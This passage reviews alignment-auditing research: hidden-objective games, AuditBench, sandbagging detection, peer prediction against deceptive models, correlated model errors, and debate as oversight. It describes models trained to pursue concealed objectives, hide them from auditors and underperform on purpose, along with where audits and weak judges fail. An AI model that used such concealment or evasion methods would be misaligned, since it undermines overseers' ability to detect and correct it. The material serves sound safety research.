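*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known game, which Anthropic ran in 2025. The hidden objective concerned *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. The trainers wrote documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the flaws. It began to exploit the other five as well, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The trainers also taught it to keep this aim secret.

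Three of the four auditing teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. About 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the main part of the sample were the invented documents. The table shows how many hours of work each team needed to discover that the model had learned about the flaws.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
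| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Prompts and replies only | more than 70 | No |

The three teams that succeeded did so by finding the invented documents. Teams 1 and 2 used *sparse autoencoders*, tools that split a model's internal activity into features and show which training texts activate each feature most. One researcher on Team 1, working alone, gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked up the active features and found the documents in 90 minutes. That time makes the tool look better than it is, because Anthropic had planned a single team with autoencoders and split it in two only after this researcher had finished.

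Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's replies, a technique called *prefilling*. Some replies then mentioned reward models and an Oxford study that the trainers had invented as the source of the flaws. The team was about to search the data for those terms when a search for a fictional person's name turned up one of the documents.

Marks and colleagues first took Team 1's success as a sign that the autoencoder had exposed hidden knowledge in the model. They later searched the data by meaning, without using the audited model. With Team 1's sentence as the query, one of the invented documents came 20th in the results. Autoencoders did succeed in some cases where the search failed, such as when the auditor had a sample of the odd behaviour but no description of it.

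The training data seems to have mattered more than the weights. Team 3 could examine the weights but in practice only prompted the model, as Team 4 did, so its main advantage was the data. The comparison is imperfect because the teams had different members, and Team 4 came from outside Anthropic. The model would list all 52 flaws when asked about the Oxford study, so Team 4 could in principle have succeeded, but it never learned what to ask about and identified fewer than 15% of the model's odd behaviours.

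The game probably exaggerates the value of training data, because a real model might acquire a bad objective through its rewards alone, without any document describing it.

Results also depend on how well the trainers teach the model not to reveal its flaws. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. Two prompting techniques had revealed the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original but revealed almost nothing from the new version. Audits limited to conversation miss some narrowly hidden behaviours.

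### Keeping the auditor fixed

A person can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers can run the same AI auditor on a game repeatedly and change only what it sees, because it can start each run with no memory of the earlier ones.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave Anthropic's game to an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many copies raised the success rate to 42%. The tools were the same in both cases, so the gain came from using the evidence better. Single agents tended to fixate on an early theory. Pooling still left room for improvement, because at a 13% success rate, just four independent runs would include at least one success about 43% of the time. Either the runs shared the same blind spots or the pooling step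 overlooked some correct answers. The 13% and 42% figures may be too high for an unfamiliar game, since the researchers had developed the agent on this one.

AuditBench, the collection of 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues released in March 2026, applies the same idea to many faults. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For every behaviour, the researchers combined two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to admit it. The auditor was always an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could chat with the audited model, and only its extra tool changed. The auditor ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

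| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or user turns, with prompts by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with prompts by a helper model | 51.6% |
| User turns, with prompts by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with prompts by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Summaries of another tool's test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

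With text completion, the model continues a passage of plain text instead of answering as an assistant. With user turns, it writes what a user might say next. Steering adds a pattern to the model's internal activity, in this case one associated with honest answers.

The helper model accounts for most of the improvement. It wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results, but it gave the agent no new access to the audited model. On its own, the agent did not use text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. So although AuditBench holds the auditor fixed and changes its tools, its largest gains come from extra ability rather than extra information.

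Some tools did supply new information. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. On the version easiest to audit, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation. Across all the behaviours, tools that read or altered internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points.

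Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool's output contains the answer but the agent fails to use it. In one case, summaries of test conversations described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for flattery. Steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time on these false leads. There was a similar problem with the specialist judge trained on insecure code, which agents used mainly to confirm their suspicions. Haiku 4.5 is a lightweight model, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same tools.

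### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An auditor with a copy of the model from before its fine-tuning can look for what changed. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token it reads. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 ordinary texts, which were unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtracted one model's activations from the other's and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens.

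They then made these averages readable. One method lists the words that the difference most resembles. Another adds an enlarged copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it writes, which pushes it towards text like its training data. For a model trained on false baking advice, the first method listed words such as "culinary", and the second made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke. The reference model here is the original model, which is no smaller than the audited model and is useful only because it has not had the fine-tuning.

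Minder and colleagues gave this material to an agent running on GPT-5 and asked it what the fine-tuning had been for. They tested it on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. With the differences and five prompts, the agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models. An agent without the differences did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. On details, 30% of the first agent's answers earned at least 4 out of 5, compared with 1% of the second's. With the differences and no prompts, the agent still identified the broad purpose for 82% of the models.

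Running the agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of GPT-5 made no clear difference, and the activation differences helped a weaker agent model even more. Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence that information can matter more than the auditor's ability.

But Minder and colleagues warn that their test models were unrealistically easy to audit. Every training example for a given model shared a theme, so the model could reduce its errors by always representing that theme, even on unrelated text. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated training data, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the AuditBench models' narrow fine-tuning may also make them easier to audit than models whose faults emerge from broader training.

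### Students that confess

Another way to give an auditor more evidence is to train a second model on the audited model's answers. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) took 14 AuditBench models that had learned to keep their behaviour secret and trained a student model to imitate each one's answers to ordinary chat requests. The students picked up the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. Under the most direct questioning, the audited models admitted their behaviour in 22% of answers on average, compared with 65% for the students, each measured at the stage of training when it confessed most.

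The extra confessions helped an auditor that did not know what to look for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read three answers at a time and tried to describe the hidden behaviour. It identified at least the topic in 78% of attempts when it read the students' answers, and in 38% when it read the audited models' own. The difference came from the answers, since the auditor was the same in both cases.

A student of this kind is a reference model with information about the audited model in its weights. The successful students were as large as the models they imitated, at 70 billion parameters, and shared the same original training. Students with 8 billion parameters gained much less from the same data. Prasanna and colleagues attribute this more to the different original training than to the size, and recommend using an earlier, weaker version of the audited model as the student. However, the 8-billion-parameter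 students differed in both size and original training, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

A confession is also not proof of a hidden behaviour. In a control experiment, students that learned from a model with no hidden behaviour almost never confessed to 12 of the 14 behaviours, but the rate reached 16.5% for the other two. Most of these false confessions seem to come from the pressure of the question, since the model gave some before it was trained as a student.

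### When a trusted reference model misleads

A model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately does badly on a test, so that the test understates its abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. The trainers prepared two sandbagging models and three honest ones, so the auditors could lose by accusing an honest one. This could not happen in Anthropic's game or AuditBench, because every model there had something to find.

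One team judged the same five models twice. It first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 with permission to train the models. The table shows the probability the team gave that each model was sandbagging. A judgment counted as correct if the team gave a sandbagger at least 90% or an honest model no more than 50%.

| Model | Truth | Without training access | With training access |
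|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team was right about one model the first time and two the second, whereas tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average.

The team could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small reference model that it knew to be honest but that had no information about the models under audit. The comparison often misled the team. The trainers had taught Cedar to imitate Llama 3.1 8B, so Cedar's deliberate mistakes looked like those of a weak model. Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with inactive layers added to make it look larger, so the team expected more from it and found its failures suspicious. The team also used the reference model to judge how much a change of prompt should improve an honest model's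 score, but different honest models responded to different prompts.

From the start, *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, gave Cedar high scores for deception on many tests. This evidence was useful, but the team did not rely on it, partly because the probes also reacted to harmless habits the trainers had planted in other models, such as using double negatives.

Training access gave the team stronger evidence. When they fine-tuned Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question, its scores rose sharply. The same method raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, so the team remained suspicious of Baobab even though it was honest. The team ran out of time before trying the method on the hacking tasks where Oak was sandbagging. In a later test, the method raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points, which would probably have exposed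 the sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

The score of two out of five therefore understates what the team could do with training access. However, the team also had more time in the second round with models it had already studied, so access was not the only thing that changed. Five models and one team are too few to estimate how often any of these methods would work.

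### The same evidence in different hands

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) compares auditors working from the same test conversations. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work, without teaching them to hide it, and added two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, along with scores and an overall report. The agent's own results exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who read the reports and the most worrying conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours.

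The agent had usually noticed the sabotage when it summarised individual conversations, but it lost these findings when it combined thousands of summaries. The harmless models also behaved erratically, which raised their average scores. The agent would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models. The human may therefore have done better partly by reading the highest-scoring conversations instead of relying on averages. An agent could follow the same procedure.

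### Searching for a fault and checking a claim

Knowing what to look for can help as much as information about the audited model. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had auditing agents try to provoke known kinds of misbehaviour in simulated coding work. For each pair of auditor and audited model, they varied only the material they gave the auditor. For one behaviour, cheating on impossible coding tasks, records of the audited model's past conduct on a related benchmark raised the average misbehaviour score in all four pairs, in one of them from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale.

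The records themselves may have contributed little, since most of the increase remained when the auditors received only the abstract of the paper describing the benchmark. Extra material could also lower the score, as in one pair where an example codebase reduced it from 4.8 to 1.3. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours. The increase from the records also disappeared when the researchers described the cheating differently.

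Finding a hidden objective is harder than refuting one stated claim, because the auditor must first think of the right hypothesis. Even with ten guesses, AuditBench's agent failed in nearly two thirds of its runs when it could only chat with the model. If the model in Anthropic's game had claimed that its training data contained nothing about flaws in reward models, an auditor with the data could have refuted the claim almost at once by searching for "reward model". Even a very small model could have run that search. The success rates in these games therefore probably understate how well an auditor with the same evidence could refute a specific false claim.

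An auditor can refute a model's general denial that it has a hidden objective only by finding one, and a failed search is weak evidence that none exists. After 160 hours, the team in the sandbagging game concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five models fit to deploy.

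## A small model that scores large ones without privileged information

In most of the cases so far, the auditor or the reference model had evidence about the claim, such as an answer key or a log. This section considers a small model that has no such evidence and may not understand the answers it is checking. *Peer prediction*, a technique from economics for surveys and crowdsourcing, scores each answer by how well it predicts other participants' answers to the same question. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the technique to language models, using scorers with as few as 135 million parameters.

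### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

A circle of radius 1 that rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3 turns 4 times. The obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii, but travelling around the larger circle adds a turn. Qiu and colleagues use this puzzle in their conference slides and mention that the person who set it for a 1982 SAT exam got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that others will say 3, but someone who says 3 has no reason to expect a 4. So a person who can't do the mathematics could look for the better solver by asking each solver to predict the other's answer.

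A dishonest solver could beat this test by predicting carefully and then answering at random, which would make the answer impossible to predict. Qiu and colleagues therefore leave the predicting to a third model, the scorer. One participant is the *source* and another is the *target*. The scorer estimates the probability of the target's answer with and without seeing the source's answer, and the source earns

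log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the source gains log 3, or 1.10. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source loses 0.69. Every participant takes a turn as source and as target, and a program adds up the results.

The scorer's prompt contains three earlier questions with both participants' answers, followed by the new question and the source's answer. The program reads the probability the scorer gives to each word of the target's actual answer, so the scorer doesn't have to output a judgment about which answer is right. The prompt includes no evidence about the question itself, so any knowledge that exposes a false answer has to come from the other participants' answers, which the audited model lacks.

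### What better information earns

Suppose an event was equally likely to have happened in any month. Ann reports the month, and Ben reports only which half of the year it was in. Ann's answer determines Ben's, raising its probability from 1/2 to 1. Ben's answer leaves six possibilities for Ann's, raising its probability from 1/12 to 1/6. As in the puzzle, only Ann can predict the other's answer. But both score log 2, or about 0.69, because the score depends on the proportional increase, and both probabilities doubled. If the scorer's probabilities are consistent, any two participants get the same score from each other, so the scores cannot rank one above the other.

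A third participant can break the tie. Suppose Cal reports whether the month's number is odd or even. Ann's answer determines both Ben's and Cal's, so she scores 1.39. Ben and Cal score only 0.69 each, because neither of their answers helps predict the other.

Ann would also earn 1.39 if she reported only the half of the year and whether the month was odd or even. That leaves three possible months, and she could make up which one it was without earning less. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a participant has no incentive to report something if it knows that nobody else has related information. A model with privileged information is often in that position, and so is a model that adds a made-up detail to an otherwise accurate answer.

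### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that all participants and scorers share a *prior*, meaning they agree in advance on how likely every combination of answers is. Each participant has a private answer and can either report it or change it first. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning no participant can expect to gain by changing its strategy while the others stay honest. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected reward. The proof relies on the fact that changing an answer without new information can only garble it, in Blackwell's sense, and a garbled answer is no better than the original for predicting the other participants' answers.

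"Honest" here means reporting what one believes, whether or not it is true. Participants could also score just as well without being honest. If they all swapped "true" and "false" in every answer, and the scorer accounted for the swap, their answers would predict one another exactly as well as before.

The second theorem allows priors to differ, provided that participants' and scorers' priors are independent draws from the same population and the differences are bounded. With probability 1 − δ, no participant can then gain more than ε by abandoning honesty, if the number of participants and the number of scorers are both at least

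[16(I₀ + L₀) / ε] · log[(I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ].

I₀ limits how strongly one answer can bear on another, L₀ limits how far priors can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. With I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 scorers. For free text of up to 1,024 characters, the paper's example, it requires about 1.6 million of each. The numbers may need to be larger, because one step of the proof has ε² where the theorem has ε. Numbers this large are sufficient but not necessary. However, the experiments used only a few models of each kind, so the theorem can't explain why they worked.

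### Tests on deceptive models

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 fields. In their training experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score, using SmolLM as the scorer. SmolLM has 135 million parameters, about 60 times fewer than the Llama model. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the ratings of a 7-billion-parameter judge. The participants were four copies of the 8B model, and only one had instructions to deceive, so SmolLM was scoring a mostly honest group.

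Other experiments tested whether the scores could identify deceptive participants. All the participants in a group were copies of one model, and some were prompted to give false but extremely convincing answers. Ordinary judges, which rated each answer from 1 to 10, did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Answers written to convince can easily fool a weak judge. Peer scores still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the scorer, and they generally worked better as the size gap widened.

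Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how much the scorer depends on the source. A scorer that can solve the problem can already predict the target's answer fairly well, so the source's answer has little effect. When the scorer can't solve it, it relies more on the source, so an honest answer helps more and a false one does more harm.

The pattern is less regular in the results for individual models. The table shows how often each model's honest copy outscored its deceptive copy (random guessing would give 50%).

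| Scorer | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | 72% | 79% | 80% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 70% | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 67% | 65% | 67% |

The smallest scorers did well, but so did Qwen 7B, even when scoring a model a fifth of its size. Qwen 3B did worse than chance on a model about twice its size. Each of these tests had only two participants, and a scorer with consistent probabilities could not have told them apart. So the scores must depend partly on something outside the theory, perhaps inconsistencies in the scorers' probabilities. Even the best pairing got about one question in five wrong, so the scores are more useful for ranking models over many questions than for judging a single claim.

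The scores also predicted correctness poorly. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 for a scorer with 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion, so answers that the larger scorer rated higher were more often wrong. The correlation for a 7-billion-parameter judge was 0.24. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label. That can explain only part of the shortfall, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.8. It also doesn't explain why one correlation was negative.

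Results also varied by subject. Across topics in mathematics, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80, but it was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is discouraging for an auditor, because an invented fact or source is closer to general knowledge than to mathematics.

Most of the deception in these experiments came from prompts or deliberate fine-tuning. One exception was MisleadLM, which became misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, and small scorers still worked well in that case. In every experiment, though, the score only ranks a participant within its group, and no fixed score marks an answer as honest.

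Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, found a similar advantage with a simpler method. They showed GPT-4o-mini two responses and asked whether both came from the same source, such as the same article. Its score was the share of same-source pairs it correctly identified plus the share of different-source pairs it correctly identified, minus 1, which gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two kinds of pair. After they altered summaries superficially, for example by changing capital letters or adding padding, the method still distinguished pairs of faithful summaries from pairs with one unfaithful summary, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.76. The same model scored 0.54 to 0.67 when asked to judge quality with the source text and about 0.5 without it, so the improvement came from changing the question. On peer reviews of scientific papers,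 however, the method's AUROC was only 0.54.

### When most participants lie

Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when honest participants lose their majority. They gave deceptive prompts to one, two or three of four copies of Llama 3.1 8B. With Mistral 7B as the scorer, the honest copies scored higher than the deceptive ones when one copy was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With SmolLM 360M as the scorer, the honest copies still scored higher against two deceptive copies, and the results against three were mixed. Even then, a deceptive copy would generally have scored better by switching to an honest answer while the others kept theirs.

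These participants all lied, but they were prompted only to give a convincing falsehood, not to agree on one. Separate lies may predict one another less well than the truth does. Suppose two participants answer true-or-false questions and each is independently right 80% of the time. They agree on 68% of questions, and if half the correct answers are "true", each earns an average of 0.066 per question. If they instead read from the same secret list of random answers, they always agree and each earns 0.69, about ten times as much.

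The theorems don't cover this strategy, because a secret list is new shared information rather than a transformation of each participant's own answer. Robertson and Koyejo note the same gap in the guarantee for their method, which can fail when participants add unhelpful overlap. Qiu and colleagues propose making the group large and diverse so that collusion is harder to arrange. In their slides, they describe such fixes as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

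A very weak scorer may also be easier to manipulate. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) shows that related scores resist manipulation only up to the error in estimating the probabilities, and a tiny model may estimate them badly.

### Mistakes that models share

Participants can repeat the same falsehood without colluding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for peer prediction, which is meant for the most capable models.

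More recent results also suggest that different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, although at least one of the models had the right answer for 98.4% of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

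Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, that is 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, and their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, though, and many items were ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most of the people rejected.

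Kohli's result weakens the case for using a larger pool to fix peer prediction's problems, because current models may lack the diversity that the second theorem assumes. Agreement is still useful when models' errors are less alike. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that consensus among different models can select correct answers better than models trained to grade each step of reasoning, and that this depends on the errors of the models in the jury being uncorrelated.

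### How much shared error an auditor can detect

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept a share equal to

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for models of the same family, which raises that rate to 9.8%. The average for models of different families was 0.26, which gives 8.2%. Choosing a checker from another family therefore lowers the rate by only 1.6 percentage points in this example. The measured rates, using probes, were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second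 kind of probe, the rate was slightly higher across families.

Measuring these rates requires knowing which claims are false. An auditor who doesn't know this can still catch some shared errors by giving both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose that two models both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 such pairs. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the auditor knows that they share at least 6 errors. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so it doesn't contradict itself and the auditor can't detect the shared error this way.

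When both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, no analysis of the verdicts alone can reveal the error, because the verdicts would be the same if both models were right.

Gorbett and colleagues ran this check on open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, after correcting for a tendency to say yes. For the typical pair of models, 8% to 37% of the statements both accepted on three datasets were false, but the contradictions proved only 2% to 11% false. The rate was below 3% on a fourth dataset of simple factual statements. Models that contradict themselves less are harder to audit this way, because more of their shared errors are consistent.

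The researchers also trained a classifier on labelled examples to find errors among the claims both models accepted. It did no better with both models' internal activity than with the better model's alone. A classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones did better than either version. The second model's agreement added little compared with a better way of reading one model's internal activity.

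### Disagreement between models

When two models disagree about a factual question, at least one is wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read an answer and measured how low a probability that model gave the answer's words. If one model confidently answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, the checker may give "1942" a low probability, a sign that the answer may be wrong. Unlike a peer score, this measure needs no third participant, but it depends on the checker's knowledge.

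On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the checker's surprise identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own uncertainty. A wider accuracy gap between the models did not help (its correlation with AUROC was 0.12). On TriviaQA, where models answer trivia questions in their own words, a stronger checker did help (the correlation was 0.63). Gorbett and Jana suggest that different training is enough for a checker to expose errors on MMLU, while trivia requires a checker that has learned facts the first model has not.

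Gorbett and Jana tested no checker that was less accurate than the model it was checking, so the MMLU result doesn't show that a weak checker can supervise a strong model. In the best pairing, both models had 7 billion parameters, but the checker answered 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 56% for the model it checked. When two models had almost the same accuracy on TriviaQA, the AUROC fell to 0.42, which is worse than chance.

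The signal also disappears when the checker makes the same error as the larger model, because it then assigns the wrong answer a high probability. Asking the checker directly whether an answer was correct was barely better than guessing on MMLU, with an AUROC of 0.52. As in the peer prediction experiments, a model's probabilities were more informative than its stated judgment.

### When every participant repeats the same falsehood

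Suppose four models all answer that the rolling circle turns 3 times. If the scorer predicted this answer, each model gets a score of about zero, and if it didn't, each gets the same positive score, so the mistake can't be detected from the scores. A fifth model that correctly answers 4 would probably get the lowest score, unless the scorer had learned that people who know the answer is 4 expect everyone else to say 3.

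An auditor who knows where a shared answer came from can correct for it. *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* does this for workers who copy their answers from a chatbot. It compares workers' answers while accounting for the chatbot's answers, so that copying earns no credit. This requires having the chatbot's answers, so it would not help with a misconception whose source the auditor doesn't have.

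Checking a few answers against the truth may be better than any peer score. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies settings such as students grading one another's work. It compares many peer-prediction schemes with a simple alternative, in which a trusted grader occasionally checks a student's evaluation and the student otherwise gets a fixed reward. The spot checks gave stronger incentives for honesty and took less of the trusted grader's time.

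An auditor who wants to rank models over many questions can therefore use peer prediction in place of a weak judge's opinion, if most participants are honest and their mistakes differ. It is of little use for checking an agent's claim that it ran its tests, because the other participants have no information about what that agent did. It also cannot replace a correct reference answer, which would expose the mistake about the circle even if every model had made it.

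## When the larger model can argue back

In all the checks so far, the audited model makes a claim and an auditor judges it. If the model can reply, it may clear up a misunderstanding, but it may also talk a less capable auditor out of a correct objection. Researchers study this problem with two set-ups. In *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer and a judge can question it. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

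### Debates about a passage the judge cannot read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested debate and consultancy with questions about science-fiction stories. GPT-4 Turbo played the debaters and the consultancy adviser, and could read the story. The judge saw only the question, one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

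| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | not tested |

A judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%, and the model judges did only slightly better. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between a model judge that had no help and one that had the story.

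Quotations were essential to this result. Debaters could mark text as a quotation, and a program checked whether it appeared in the story word for word. The researchers told judges to trust only the quotations that passed. When debaters could argue but not quote, model judges became less accurate, because debaters could more easily lie about a story the judge had never seen. When debaters could only quote, judges did better than when they saw both quotations and arguments, so the debaters' own words mostly helped the side that was wrong.

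More persuasive models made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. In debate, persuasiveness helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one, but in consultancy, an adviser arguing for a wrong answer had no opponent to point out the errors.

In these experiments the stronger side had the information, which is the reverse of a small auditor using privileged information to check a larger model. Both debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment had the story, so each could notice when the other quoted it out of context.

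*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. On the three tasks with a hidden article, debate beat both consultancy and no help for every judge except Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than with no help. All the judges did best when they could read the article themselves. Debate is probably a poor substitute for giving the judge the evidence directly, unless the record is too long for the judge to use.

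### Debates with nothing hidden

Debate helped less when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On Kenton and colleagues' five text tasks of this kind, judges were still more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but not reliably more accurate than when they worked alone. Debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters.

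Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have given anyway, which is closer to how an audited model would behave. Judges found a single adviser about equally convincing when its answer was right and when it was wrong. When the model faced an opponent, judges rejected its wrong answers far more often, though they also rejected more of its right ones.

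In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debates in which one model solves a coding or logic problem and a critic decides whether it agrees with the solution before either side argues. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debaters and judge, and made no difference in the other two. They found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them.

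Neither condition held in the other two pairings. When gpt-oss-20B judged alone or with one adviser, it did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. When the transcript included a critic, that share fell to 16–31%. With only five pairings, the experiment can't show whether both conditions are necessary or just tend to occur with more capable models.

The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds changed few verdicts. Longer exchanges may matter more in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers weakened a judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to short replies. An extra turn of debate then made the judge's verdicts more reliable during training, although it had not helped the normal judge.

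### People and weaker models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared human and model judges on 100 pairs of statements about ten topics in science and technology, including supersonic aircraft, black hole images and exascale computing. One statement in each pair was true, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement. Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. The table shows the share who chose correctly.

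| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
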